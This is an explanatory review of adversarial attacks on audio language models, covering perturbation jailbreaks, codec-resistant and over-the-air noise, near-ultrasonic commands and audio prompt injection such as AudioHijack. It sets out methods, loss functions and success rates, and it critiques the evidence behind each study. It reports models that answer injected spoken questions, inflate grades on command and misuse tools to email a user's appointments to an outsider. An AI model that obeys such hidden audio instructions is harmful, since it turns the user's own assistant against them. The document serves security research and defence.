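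A limit on the largest change, such as ε, does not fix the signal-to-noise ratio, which also depends on how loud the recording is. On a scale from −1 to 1, changing every sample by 0.02 gives a ratio of 14 decibels if the speech has an average amplitude of 0.1, and 8 decibels if the average amplitude is 0.05.

Even a correctly calculated ratio doesn't determine what people notice. Two recordings can both have a ratio of 20 decibels when one has a steady hiss that is obvious in every pause and the other has all of its changes hidden under loud vowels. Ziv and colleagues cite earlier research in which simple measures of this kind matched listeners' judgements poorly.

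Listening tests are better, but their results depend on what listeners are asked. Someone who compares a recording with the original may detect a change that they would miss on a single hearing. Someone who hears noise may blame a bad microphone, which is enough for many attackers. Asking whether listeners can still make out the words tests only whether the speech is intelligible, not whether they notice the change.

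### Attacking the answer, the tokens or the encoder

Kang and colleagues target the model's final answer, Ma and colleagues target the sequence of audio tokens, and Ziv and colleagues target the encoder's vectors. Attacks that target earlier stages of the system need less access to it.

| Where the attack aims | Access needed | Models | Success rate | What counted as success | Effect on the sound |
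|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Weights of the whole model | SpeechGPT, Qwen2-Audio, Llama-Omni | 60.3, 88.4 and 75.1% | A language model judged the answer harmful | Extra noise that resembles street sounds |
| Audio tokens | Tokeniser, speech synthesiser and loss values | SpeechGPT | 89% | Mainly manual review | Noise throughout, with reduced quality |
| Encoder | Encoder weights | Qwen2-Audio | 72.8 to 92.6%, depending on the target | The output matched the target text exactly, or with minor spelling variants for one of the three targets | Changes of up to 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, with no listening test |

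All of these are open models from 2023 and 2024. The methods' success rates aren't comparable, because each study set a different task and scored it differently.

The results for the models' final answers come from 520 spoken harmful requests. Adding noise raised the share of requests that got harmful answers from 5.3 to 60.3 per cent on SpeechGPT and from 1.5 to 88.4 per cent on Qwen2-Audio. Llama-Omni is a poor test of the attack because it gave harmful answers to 52.3 per cent of the requests even without the noise.

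Kang and colleagues leave the harmful request intact and add noise after it, shaped to sound like a car horn, for example. A bystander would still hear the harmful request, so the method suits a user attempting a jailbreak better than a third party trying to deceive a user. According to the abstract, listening tests confirmed that the audio was indistinguishable from natural sounds. But the main results give only a score that combines human ratings with two automatic measures, so they don't show what the listeners noticed. That score averaged 0.713, compared with 1 for unaltered recordings.

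*AdvWave* also reports almost complete success against GPT-4o's speech service. In that experiment, a language model repeatedly reworded each request and a synthesiser read the new version aloud, so the result is evidence about changes of wording, which any user can try, and not about computed noise.

The token attack keeps the spoken harmful question and adds tokens that make the model more likely to answer it. Ma and colleagues tested 60 questions. Speech without the extra tokens succeeded on 23 per cent of them, and a spoken fictional scenario succeeded on 75 per cent. Token sequences with no harmful speech succeeded on 83 per cent, only about four questions fewer than the full attack. The audible question therefore seems to add little to what the noise achieves alone.

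Ma and colleagues call their attack white-box, although it uses neither the model's weights nor its gradients. It does require the probability that the model will give a chosen answer, which a company selling a voice service has little reason to reveal. They acknowledge that the noise reduces sound quality, which they measured with software instead of human listeners.

SpeechGPT, which has only 1,000 audio tokens, resisted the smooth approximation of Chen and colleagues better than the other discrete models did, but the token search succeeded against it. The two results don't contradict each other, because the attacks had different goals and Chen and colleagues were trying to keep their changes hard to hear. The results suggest that a small token list protects a model mainly against quiet attacks. It may even help an attacker who doesn't mind being heard, since there are fewer tokens to try.

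The encoder attack never calculates what the language model will write. Ziv and colleagues synthesised the words they wanted the model to hear and passed them through the encoder, which gave a sequence of *L* vectors, *b*<sub>1</sub> to *b*<sub>L</sub>. They then looked for a change that makes the encoder produce nearly the same sequence from other recordings. If *a*<sub>t</sub> is the vector that the altered recording produces at position *t*, the loss is

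$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\left(1-\frac{a_t\cdot b_t}{\lVert a_t\rVert\,\lVert b_t\rVert}\right) .$$

Each term is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. Leaving out the language model halved the memory needed and made each step 3.7 times as fast as working back from the final output.

The three targets were a wake phrase, a household security command and a threatening statement. An attack succeeded if the model wrote exactly the target words, though Ziv and colleagues also accepted common variant spellings of the wake phrase. A success shows that the model recognized the target instead of the real speech, but not that it would have carried out the command, since the experiment didn't connect it to any devices.

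Safety training wasn't much of an obstacle in this experiment either. Ziv and colleagues conclude that safeguards at or after the language model are not enough against an attack on the encoder. That is reasonable for commands that look harmless, since a model has no reason to refuse them. But if a request is plainly harmful and the encoder's output closely matches its output for ordinary speech, the language model should refuse about as often as if someone had said the request aloud. The encoder attack lets an attacker put words into a recording, but by itself it doesn't make the model more likely to act on them.

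### One change for many recordings

The calculations of Carlini and Wagner produce a change that fits one recording. A universal perturbation works on many, including recordings that the attacker has never heard. To find one, the attacker minimises the average loss over a collection of *n* recordings:

$$\min_{\delta}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}(x_i+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_j|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon .$$

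This is a harder problem because the change can't exploit the details of any one recording. But an attacker could compute it in advance and then mix it into someone else's recording without further calculation.

Ziv and colleagues computed one universal perturbation for each target, using recordings of people reading books aloud. They tested it on 1,000 recordings from each of three other collections, which included telephone-style speech in American, British and Australian accents. The lowest success rate was 61.0 per cent, for the wake phrase added to one-second clips of single words, and the highest was 97.7 per cent.

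Gupta and colleagues looked for perturbations that would work with any harmful request as well as any recording. They attacked SALMONN-7B, whose language model, Vicuna, has no separate input or output filters. They computed the perturbations with an empty text prompt, making the model more likely to write any of 66 derogatory sentences rather than an answer to a particular request. They then paired the altered audio with typed requests that SALMONN normally refuses.

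The universal version is one second of noise played before a recording. It was computed from four recordings and tested on a fifth, with each of the five serving as the test in turn. The success rate ranged from 20.0 to 36.7 per cent and averaged 28.3. The noise worked better when played alone, at 40.0 per cent. Ordinary random noise made the model answer about 8 per cent of the requests it had previously refused, so its refusals were already fragile.

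Some of the perturbations designed for hateful requests also made SALMONN more likely to answer requests about illegal activity and violence, though it still answered most simple reasoning questions correctly. The universal noise drew toxic replies to 14 of 24 harmless prompts, some of which were empty. This suggests that the noise changes how the model responds in general more than it unlocks particular answers.

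### What the noise encodes

A listener hears only a burst of noise or a faint hiss, but SALMONN's design let Gupta and colleagues see what the encoders detected in it. They repeatedly recorded the Whisper transcript and the BEATs sound labels while computing each perturbation.

When Gupta and colleagues put no limit on the change, the noise was transcribed as words. A clip of music was transcribed as hostile first-person statements, which gave the paper its title, *I am bad*. A child's question about the world's highest mountain gradually became a statement about hate. "Speech" also appeared among the top sound labels for recordings that had originally contained none. The attack succeeded more often at moments when the transcript was especially unpleasant. The researchers infer that the most effective noise works by putting toxic language into the model's input in a form that people can't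 make out.

This fits what happened, but the transcripts are limited evidence. Whisper tends to output words even when the audio contains none, and in the same experiments it transcribed silence as a word. A hostile transcript therefore shows only that Whisper's decoder processes the noise much as it would hostile speech. SALMONN's language model receives the encoder's vectors by another route and may use them differently.

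Hidden speech can't fully explain the quieter perturbations. When Gupta and colleagues restricted the noise to keep it hard to hear, the transcript and sound labels stayed correct, yet the attacks still succeeded 7 to 40 per cent of the time. A filter that reads the transcript might therefore catch the crude versions of this attack but would miss the quiet ones.

The study covers one old model and five starting recordings. Gupta and colleagues expected similar results from other models that use an adapter, but they didn't test any.

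### Harmless-sounding carriers

Most jailbreaks include the harmful request somewhere in the input, but *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that leaves it out. The recordings contain a question about the weather or a greeting, which the paper calls the carrier, and the perturbation makes the model respond with harmful text.

The attack has two steps. The first searches for a harmful answer that the model would write. It alters a recording, samples several answers, has a judge score how harmful they are, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely in the next round. The second step targets the highest-scoring answer and computes a change to the carrier that makes the model write it. The idea is that it's easier to make the model produce a text in its own style than one written by somebody else, though the paper doesn't compare the two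 directly.

Dingeto and colleagues used newer models than the other studies: two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-Multimodal and two versions of Google's Gemma-3n. All are from 2025 but are small open models, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. On a set of 100 harmful requests, the average success rate was 46.4, 59.0 or 74.8 per cent, depending on which of three judges scored the answers. On a second set of only 23 requests, it ranged from 70.5 to 80.9 per cent.

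The lowest figures are probably the most reliable. For Phi-4-Multimodal, the first step found a clearly harmful answer to only 40 per cent of the 100 requests. One judge rated 34 per cent of the final attacks successful, which is consistent with that. The other two rated 73 per cent successful, so they must have accepted many answers that the first step's judge had not rated clearly harmful.

The claim that the changes are subtle has little support. The main experiments allowed changes of up to 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, ten times the limit that Ziv and colleagues set. If the speech had an average amplitude of 0.1, a change that stayed at this limit would have four times the power of the speech. The actual changes may have been smaller on average, but the score on an automatic measure of intelligibility fell to 0.70, compared with about 1 for clean speech.

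Six listeners were asked whether each recording sounded like the carrier sentence, and all said yes every time. They knew from the question which sentence to listen for, and they weren't asked whether they heard any noise. The test shows that people could recognise the sentence and that the attack didn't depend on a harmful request they could hear, but not that they would have found nothing wrong with the recording.

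Allowing a larger change didn't steadily improve the attack. On the smaller Qwen model, it succeeded on 20 of the 23 requests at the tightest limit, 15 at the next and 19 at the loosest. Gupta and colleagues also found no consistent relation between the limit and the attack's success, and some of their best results came under the strictest limits. A looser limit can't make the best possible attack worse, because it permits every change that a tighter one does. The drops must come from the search getting stuck, from chance, or from the gap between the loss and the judge's score. So none of these experiments shows how small a change could be and still work.

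The method is of little use to someone who wants forbidden information, since its first step already produces the harmful answer. It is more useful to a third party who wants someone else's assistant to respond to an innocent-sounding recording with harmful text. Dingeto and colleagues imagine such a recording spreading in a viral video and taking control of household devices. However, they tested only text answers and fed the audio files directly to the models, without compressing them or playing them through a loudspeaker.

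## Do the attacks survive compression, loudspeakers and unfamiliar models?

Attacks can often survive compression or playback in a room if the attacker prepares for those conditions, but they have had much less success against unfamiliar models. When a researcher feeds a file straight into a model, the model receives exactly the numbers the researcher computed. In ordinary use, the recording is usually altered first. A messaging app compresses a voice note, and a sound played in a room picks up echoes on its way to the microphone. The attacker may also have no access to the model that receives the recording.

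### What compression removes

A lossy codec makes a recording smaller by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to miss. It splits the sound into short stretches and frequency bands, estimates how much error would go unnoticed in each band, and stores the band just precisely enough to keep the error below that level. The bit rate, in kilobits per second, limits how much data it can use for each second of sound. At low bit rates, it stores everything more coarsely and drops many of the high frequencies.

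This rounding erases small changes, much as audio tokens do. It should especially weaken perturbations designed to be inaudible. Qin and colleagues hid their changes under louder speech, where a codec saves space by storing the sound less precisely.

Researchers have proposed compression as a defence. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study in which MP3 compression removed perturbations aimed at DeepSpeech, and WaveGuard, a detector that flags a recording if processing it changes the transcript. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues computed a noise that made Qwen2-Audio output a wake phrase every time. After compression with EnCodec, a neural codec, the noise never worked at bit rates up to 12 kilobits per second and worked half the time at 24.

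### Building an attack from what the codec keeps

Roh and colleagues argue that compression is an attack surface. A codec must preserve the important parts of a sound, so an attacker can look for a change that consists mostly of those parts. Their method searches among the sounds that a neural codec can represent, instead of adjusting the waveform directly, and tests during the search whether the result survives compression.

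They compared it with a waveform attack that was prepared for compression in the same way and made an equally strong change. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for 50 spoken banking requests to Qwen2-Audio. An attack succeeded if the model's output contained the attacker's text word for word.

| Codec and bit rate | Change built from the codec's sounds | Change to the waveform |
|---|---|---|
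| Opus, 16 | 10 | 2 |
| Opus, 64 | 80 | 24 |
| Opus, 128 | 88 | 26 |
| MP3, 64 | 74 | 22 |
| MP3, 128 | 88 | 24 |
| AAC, 128 | 2 | 0 |

Both attacks were prepared only for Opus, the codec used by messaging apps and internet calls, yet the new method still worked after MP3 compression. It put 88.4 per cent of the energy of its changes to the audio below 4,000 hertz, where codecs use most of their bits, compared with 70.1 per cent for the waveform attack.

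AAC compression, which is common in streaming, removed most of the change to speech that the attack on Qwen2-Audio relied on. It was less effective on Qwen2.5-Omni, where AAC at 128 kbps reduced the banking attack's success rate from 82 to 66 per cent. The change survived better in music than in speech because music's strong bass leads AAC to preserve more at low frequencies. An attack seeking a false copyright clearance for a song succeeded 84.4 per cent of the time on Qwen2.5-Omni after AAC.

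The paper's headline average success rate is 85.5 per cent for Opus at moderate bit rates, but results varied widely. On Audio Flamingo 3, the third model, the banking attack succeeded only 44 per cent of the time even without compression. On Qwen2.5-Omni, an attack on a system that screens job interviews succeeded with 84 per cent of English recordings but only 20.8 per cent of Mandarin ones. Longer target texts were harder to produce, and the attack failed at 32 words, although that test used only three recordings.

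The signal-to-noise ratio in the banking comparison was about 5.8 decibels, so the change to the audio had roughly half the amplitude of the speech. In a test on 19 pieces of music, the ratio averaged about −1 decibel, so the change was slightly stronger than the music. The altered speech scored as highly intelligible on a software measure, but that doesn't show whether listeners would notice the change.

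Roh and colleagues write that no earlier attack had survived compression. But Chen, Song and colleagues report in *AUDIOJAILBREAK* that a sound appended to the user's speech still worked more than 90 per cent of the time after MP3 or AAC compression. They had set no limit on the size of that change, which probably helped. Compression therefore offers some protection against faint changes, but much less if the change is loud or the attacker has planned for compression.

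### What a room does to a sound

Sound from a loudspeaker reaches a microphone directly and also by bouncing off walls and furniture. If *x*<sub>t</sub> is the sound played at time *t*, the microphone receives approximately

$$y_t = \sum_{k} r_k\,x_{t-k} + n_t ,$$

where *n*<sub>t</sub> is background noise and *r*<sub>k</sub> is the strength of the echo that arrives *k* steps late. The list of all the *r*<sub>k</sub>, called the room impulse response, is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click.

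An echo that travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound arrives about 10 milliseconds later, which is 160 numbers later in a typical speech recording. Each number that reaches the model is then a mixture of values from different points in the attacker's file. A computed perturbation depends on many small changes pushing in the same direction, and this mixing can make them cancel out. Loudspeakers and microphones also strengthen some frequencies and weaken others.

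Attackers can prepare by computing one change that works, on average, across *M* simulated rooms:

$$\min_{\delta}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}\big((x+\delta) * r^{(i)}\big) .$$

Here the asterisk means adding the echoes of room *i*. The approach resembles the one for universal perturbations, with rooms in place of recordings.

Sadasivan and colleagues simulated simpler distortions when computing their noise. They played the noise through a laptop's loudspeaker, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to Qwen2-Audio. Noise computed without any distortions never succeeded, and neither did noise computed with time shifts and added background noise. Combining time shifts with missing frequency bands raised the success rate to 70 per cent, and using all three distortions raised it to 100 per cent.

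That 100 per cent means the model wrote the target in all ten answers the researchers sampled. They don't say how far the phone was from the laptop, and nobody spoke while the phone recorded the noise. The targets included commands to delete calendar entries and send money, but the model only had to write the words, since it wasn't connected to a calendar or bank account. Telling the model to ignore background noise did not stop the version of the attack that produced the wake phrase.

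The noise was easier to disrupt after it had been played aloud and recorded on an iPhone. Changing the original file's sample rate by 20 per cent had no effect on the attack, but the same change to the recording stopped it. Full noise reduction and EnCodec also stopped the recorded version. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that an attacker who knew about these defences could prepare for them too.

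They also computed noise meant only to disrupt the model's understanding of a user. In their laptop-and-phone test, a measure of the model's uncertainty about its transcript averaged 14 with this noise, 3 with random noise and 1 with neither. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) found a similar effect on a speech recogniser, using 100 utterances from three speakers. When a phone recorded speech from a loudspeaker, the recogniser got 7.45 per cent of the words wrong for ordinary speech and 78.23 per cent for altered speech, so playback alone didn't cause the extra errors. However, the test used only one indoor setting, with the phone facing the loudspeaker, and ruining a transcript is easier than controlling what it contains.

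### Sound played after the user has spoken

An attacker who wants to interfere with someone else's conversation usually can't know what that person will say or when. Chen, Song and colleagues avoid having to synchronise with the speech by waiting until the user has finished. A detector picks up the pause and plays the attacker's sound, on average 25 milliseconds later. The sound has to work after any request, so they computed it using several requests. When they used only one, the success rate on new requests fell to almost zero.

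In the main test, the user asked a harmless question and an added sound made the model rudely refuse to answer. This would make the assistant less useful, but it is easier than extracting dangerous instructions, and safety training rarely covers it. When the sound was computed for a particular request and supplied as a file, the attack succeeded close to 100 per cent of the time on all eight open models.

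In the physical tests, one loudspeaker played the user's request, another played the attacker's sound, and an iPhone 15 Plus recorded both. The room measured 10 by 4 metres, with an air conditioner running and faint traffic noise. On Qwen-Audio, the attack failed completely unless the researchers had prepared it for echoes. With that preparation, the results across the eight models were as follows.

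| Distance | Success per try | Requests with at least one success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 66–84% | 94–100% |
| 2 metres | 40–68% | 40–92% |
| 3 metres | 22–44% | 30–70% |

The success rate per try matters more to an attacker who gets only one chance. Six of the eight models lost exactly 16 points between one and two metres and exactly 24 more between two and three. That is strangely regular for measurements made in a room, so an independent replication would be valuable.

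Listeners would also have noticed the attack, because the room tests used a version with an audible spoken instruction. Chen, Song and colleagues disguised other versions as music, sound effects or harmless speech, but they tested those on files rather than in a room. Timing may matter less with full-duplex products, which keep listening while they reply. The researchers argue such a model would also take in a late sound, but they measured delays only up to 100 milliseconds.

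### Commands above the range of hearing

Another way to avoid notice is to use frequencies that people can't hear. DolphinAttack did this to voice assistants in 2017 by exploiting an imperfection in microphones. For an input *s*, a microphone's output is roughly

$$a\,s + b\,s^2 .$$

The squared term creates new frequencies. If tones of 30,000 and 31,000 hertz arrive together, it produces a tone at their difference, 1,000 hertz, which is well within the range of speech. An attacker can therefore shift a spoken command to frequencies too high to hear, and the microphone will shift part of it back into the audible range.

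DolphinAttack needed special ultrasonic equipment. A later attack, NUIT, used ordinary loudspeakers, which can reproduce sounds at the upper edge of hearing, but like its predecessors it was designed for short commands. In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the same principle to send longer jailbreaks by correcting in advance for the distortion that loudspeakers, air and microphones introduce. They tested an iPhone 14 Pro, a Redmi Note 12 and a separate microphone.

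The model failed to refuse 78 per cent of the requests when the loudspeaker was one metre from the iPhone, and 76 per cent at four metres. With background noise or conversation, the rate was 72 to 78 per cent. It was 70 per cent when the loudspeaker was at right angles to the microphone and 68 per cent with the Redmi phone. In a separate test, 32 people did no better than guessing when they tried to tell recordings with the hidden signal from those without it.

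This shows that current phones can still pick up speech sent this way, but not that a current assistant would obey it. The researchers built their own cascade, in which an Alibaba service transcribed the recordings and Grok-4 received the text. Most of the jailbreak's effect also came from its wording. Without its template, the share of requests that the model didn't refuse fell from 78 to 17.8 per cent. The inaudible channel would be more useful for sending commands to someone else's device, which Ling and colleagues consider possible but didn't test.

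The signal may be hard to detect afterwards. The iPhone and the separate microphone filtered out the high frequencies before saving the recording but kept the speech those frequencies had produced. The Redmi phone kept the high frequencies, so software could in principle look for them in its recordings.

In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) placed commands on top of a user's speech in ten ways, including a version of DolphinAttack, which uses ultrasound. On generated audio files, that version had the highest average success rate across 11 models, 81.55 per cent. However, many speech models take audio sampled 16,000 times per second, which can't represent frequencies above 8,000 hertz. They can receive an ultrasonic command only after a microphone, or a simulation of one, has shifted it below that limit. The file results therefore can't show how often the attack would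 work in a room.

In physical tests by Liu and colleagues, inaudible commands weakened more with distance than audible ones in a foreign language or dialect. Ling and colleagues saw almost no decline up to four metres, perhaps because they corrected for distortion and had no user talking at the same time. Liu and colleagues also report that selected attacks worked on a Doubao AI smartphone, a commercial phone with a built-in assistant. They present their physical results as evidence from particular cases, which is reasonable because so much depends on the device and the room.

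### Models the attacker has never seen

Whether an attack transfers depends on how similarly two models respond to the same change. Suppose an attacker makes a small change δ in the direction that most increases some score on model A, such as the log-probability of a chosen answer. To a first approximation, the same score on model B changes by

$$\Delta s_B \approx \lVert\delta\rVert\,\lVert g_B\rVert\cos\theta ,$$

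where *g*<sub>B</sub> is B's gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. If the gradients point the same way, the attack transfers fully. If they are unrelated, the change affects model B about as little as random noise would.

Separately trained models usually have somewhat similar gradients, since they learn some of the same patterns from speech. Sharing an encoder should make the gradients more similar, because both are computed back through that encoder and so tend to point towards the changes in the audio to which it is most sensitive.

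How much a shared encoder helps an attack transfer between models probably depends on the attack's target. An attack that makes the encoder's output resemble ordinary speech has a good chance of transferring, because any model built on that encoder must be able to process ordinary speech. An attack computed from one model's final answer may depend on details of that model's adapter or language model that other models don't share.

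Chen, Song and colleagues used the second kind of attack. They computed changes to harmful requests on eight open models, then tried the altered requests on other models. Changes computed on Qwen-Audio never worked on its successor, Qwen2-Audio, even in ten tries, although both models' encoders derive from Whisper. Changes computed on any other model worked on Qwen2-Audio in at most 1.8 per cent of tries. SpeechGPT, which uses discrete tokens from a different kind of encoder, gave harmful answers in 1.4 to 5.0 per cent of tries.

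Audio changes computed on Qwen-Audio succeeded on 100 per cent of the requests put to SALMONN within ten tries, but perhaps only three requests were counted. The researchers left out requests that a model answered without an attack, and SALMONN's rates are all multiples of a third. The codec attack of Roh and colleagues did not transfer between any of its three models. There is good reason to expect that sharing an encoder helps the attacker, but the effect has still not been measured, because none of these experiments changed only the encoder.

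No harmful request with a computed change worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio, now an old model. The appended sound worked on 13 to 34 per cent of requests within ten tries, depending on the model used to compute it. But that sound included the audible spoken instruction, which GPT-4o-Audio may simply have followed, so the result is weak evidence that the computed part transferred. Chen, Wang and colleagues do report some transfer of their hidden instructions to services from Microsoft and Mistral.

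Wording transfers between models more easily than computed noise, because different language models can interpret the same sentences, while a computed waveform may work only on the model it was made for. Jailbreaks that Ling and colleagues prepared with open text models got the commercial model GLM-4-Air to answer up to 94 per cent of requests.

### Files, rooms and products

The next table separates the settings in which these attacks worked. In tests through the air, researchers usually recorded the sound first and gave the recording to a model later, so the tests left out any extra checks a live assistant applies. The rates come from different tasks, so they can't be ranked.

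| Attack | Files, open models | Files, commercial models | Through the air | Live product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codec-resistant change (Roh and colleagues) | 74–90% on Qwen2-Audio after Opus or MP3 at 64–192; 2% after AAC | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Computed noise (Sadasivan and colleagues) | 100% on Qwen2-Audio | Not tested | 100% in one laptop-and-phone test | Not tested |
| Appended sound (Chen, Song and colleagues) | Nearly 100% on eight models | 13–34% on GPT-4o-Audio within ten tries | 66–84% per try at 1 metre, 22–44% at 3 metres | Not tested |
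| Near-ultrasonic jailbreak (Ling and colleagues) | Not the aim of the test | Not the aim of the test | 78% not refused at 1 metre, 76% at 4 metres, with Grok-4 reading a transcript | Not tested |
| Commands over the user's speech (Liu and colleagues) | 33–56%, averaged over ten methods | 27–69% on Gemini models and GPT-4o-Audio | Worked, with inaudible commands fading fastest | Selected attacks worked on a Doubao phone |

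## Hidden instructions in recordings that a voice assistant hears

In audio prompt injection, the attacker controls only a recording, and the victim is the user who gives it to an assistant. Chen and colleagues got three open models to look up the victim's appointments and email them to an outsider in 59 to 95 per cent of attempts.

Attackers who hide instructions in a recording have a harder task than users attempting a jailbreak, because they don't know what the victim will ask and usually get one chance with each victim. But they can reach many people with the same recording, so a success rate that sounds reassuring for a jailbreak may be worrying for prompt injection. If 2,000 people gave the recording to a vulnerable assistant and it worked only 5 per cent of the time, about 100 assistants would follow the hidden instructions.

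### The first demonstration

In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) computed perturbations that carried an instruction and blended them into pictures and recordings. When a user asked about the altered file, the model either wrote text the attacker had chosen or followed the attacker's instruction for the rest of the conversation.

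The second effect is possible because a language model processes the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, before each new reply. If the perturbation makes the first reply contain an instruction, that instruction stays in the conversation and can influence every later reply. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also pointed out that cutting a model off from the internet doesn't protect it, since the user can introduce the attack by uploading the file.

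They demonstrated the attack with examples on two open models, LLaVA, which takes images, and PandaGPT, which also takes sound. Chen and colleagues note that the changes to the sound had no size limit and people could hear them. The examples showed that the attack was possible, but not how often it would succeed or whether a victim would notice.

### Instructions that anyone can hear

An attacker doesn't need gradients if the assistant follows instructions from any voice in the recording. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five models. A synthetic voice read the abstract of a research paper, and the user typed a question about it. The researchers added a second, spoken question to the recording, and the attack succeeded if the model answered that one instead.

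The table shows the percentage of the time each model resisted. It includes a version where the developer's instructions told the model to ignore competing instructions in the audio, and a separate test where the researchers added sounds such as running water instead of speech.

| Model | Resisted the spoken question | Resisted it after a warning | Resisted added sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 3 | 5 | 26 |
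| Qwen2-Audio | 10 | 32 | 10 |
| SALMONN-7B | 48 | 75 | 64 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 92 | 98 | 32 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 94 | 96 | 19 |

GPT-4o-Audio almost always answered the question injected into the recording instead of the typed one. OpenAI built the model to answer people who speak to it, and nothing in the recording identified the second voice as an outsider's. The injected questions were also harmless and on the same subject as the typed ones, so safety training did not lead the model to ignore them.

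Hou and colleagues found that models that followed instructions better tended to resist hidden ones less, though five models provide only weak evidence of this. As with jailbreaks, a model can also seem to resist because it didn't understand the instruction. SALMONN resisted about three times as often when the added speech played at the fastest speed tested as at the slowest, perhaps because it understood less of it. The user's question was always typed, so Phi-4-Multimodal may have done well only because it gives typed text priority, and it might do worse when the user speaks too.

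The results for added sounds are harder to interpret. In one example, the researchers added the sound of a flushing toilet to an office conversation, and a model concluded that the conversation took place in a bathroom, as a person might have. Hou and colleagues also describe Phi-4-Multimodal as especially resistant to such sounds, although it ranks second from last in their own figures.

In a third test, the recording included a stereotype about men or women, and the user asked whether the speaker was suited to some role. GPT-4o-Audio's answers hardly changed, making it the most robust of the five. It ignored a prejudiced remark but answered a stranger's question, which would make sense if its safety training covered offensive content but not whose instructions to follow.

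Hou and colleagues also attacked models that were grading recordings, by adding a spoken claim that the recording deserved a top score. Let *μ*<sub>0</sub> be the average score for bad recordings, *μ*<sub>w</sub> their average with the claim added, and *μ*<sub>g</sub> the average for good recordings. Leaving aside a small constant that prevents division by zero, their index of robustness is

$$1-\frac{|\mu_w-\mu_0|}{|\mu_g-\mu_0|}\,(1-p) ,$$

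where *p* is the *p*-value of the change, which is close to zero when the change is unlikely to be chance. If bad recordings normally scored 2, good ones scored 5 and the claim raised the bad ones to 4.4, the index would be about 0.2.

Qwen-Omni-Turbo scored 0.04 on judgements of audio quality, which means the claim led it to rate bad recordings almost as highly as good ones. SALMONN scored 0.99, but a model that gave every recording the same mark would score a perfect 1. The weakness matters for companies that use a model to grade interviews or customer calls, because the person being graded often supplies the recording.

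### A harmful request beneath a harmless one

In VoxSafeBench's overlap test, Wang and colleagues played an ordinary request, such as a question about the weather, with an unsafe request spoken underneath. The model was supposed to answer the first and ignore or refuse the second. Depending on the model and language, 4.7 to 15.2 per cent of the answers were unsafe.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the overlap was responsible by playing the hidden requests on their own. Depending on the model, 46.8 to 81.6 per cent of the unsafe answers were to requests that the same model handled safely when it heard them alone. The researchers call this share the overlap-induced conversion rate and describe overlap as a jailbreak unique to speech.

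These percentages leave out all the safe answers, so they make the problem look more common than it is. Kimi-Audio had the highest conversion rate, but it gave only about 38 unsafe answers to 552 recordings. The overlap accounted for about 31 of those, or 6 per cent of the recordings. Across the eight models, this share ranged from 4 to 8 per cent. Each model's conversion rate is based on only 27 to 77 unsafe answers, so small differences between models mean little.

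The overlap seems to weaken refusal, possibly for the same reason that surrounding a harmful request with harmless material does. But the low overall rate doesn't show that models are good at ignoring hidden speech, because they may sometimes have failed to make it out. The hidden requests were also plainly harmful, unlike many prompt injections.

### How AudioHijack works

Chen and colleagues presented their method, AudioHijack, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. They first considered two simpler approaches. Mixing a spoken command into the recording works only on models that follow spoken instructions, and the victim can hear the command. Altering the recording until its vectors match those of a written instruction tends to fail because the vectors for sound and text lie in different regions. Ziv and colleagues had avoided this problem by imitating the vectors of speech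 instead.

Like the attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, AudioHijack instead changes what the model writes. This suits tool misuse particularly well because the altered recording can make the model write a tool call without having to interpret the call as the user's request.

Chen and colleagues had to overcome three obstacles to make the attack work on many models, with unknown requests and without alerting the victim. One was the rounding step in models with audio tokens, which blocks gradients, and they solved it with a smooth mixture of codes. They couldn't use the common shortcut of calculating gradients as if the rounding had never happened, because the encoder's vectors and the language model's embeddings have different lengths.

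The attacker also doesn't know what the user will request, and a recording computed for one request often fails with another. Chen and colleagues therefore computed each recording using a varied set of practice requests, both typed and spoken, much as others had computed universal perturbations using a varied set of recordings.

They also tried to control the model's attention. In a language model, attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The weights add up to 1, so if the recording gets a larger share, the user's request and everything else must share less. When attacks failed on new requests, Chen and colleagues saw attention move from the recording to the request. They measured the recording's average share as

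$$A=\frac{1}{LH\,|Q|}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{k\in K}W^{(l,h)}_{q,k} .$$

*L* is the number of layers and *H* is the number of attention heads, which are parallel attention calculations within a layer. *Q* is the set of tokens in the reply the attacker wants, and *K* is the set of tokens from the recording. *W* is the weight that a reply token gives to a recording token. The attack adds a penalty whenever *A* falls below a chosen level.

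A comparison on Voxtral-Mini, a small open model from the French company Mistral, shows how much each idea contributed. Recordings computed for a single pair of requests succeeded with 18 to 65 per cent of new requests, depending on the intended behaviour. With many practice requests, the rate was always above 77 per cent. The attention penalty added 11 to 33 percentage points for recordings computed with a single pair and 1 to 14 for those computed with many requests. Practising on varied requests therefore seems to matter more than the penalty. Attention to the recording also rose during the computation without the penalty, which suggests that capturing attention is part of how the attack works.

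The last obstacle was that the victim might notice the changes to the recording. Added noise tends to sound like electronic hiss, so Chen and colleagues disguised their changes as echo. AudioHijack starts from a real room's echo pattern and adjusts it separately for each short stretch of the recording until the model produces the chosen reply. A second penalty keeps the result close to natural echo, and a final step restores the original loudness.

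### How often the attack worked

Chen and colleagues attacked 13 open models, nine with continuous features, three with audio tokens and one hybrid. They aimed for six kinds of misbehaviour:

- claiming to be unable to hear the recording
- refusing a harmless request
- stating something false
- giving the user a phishing link
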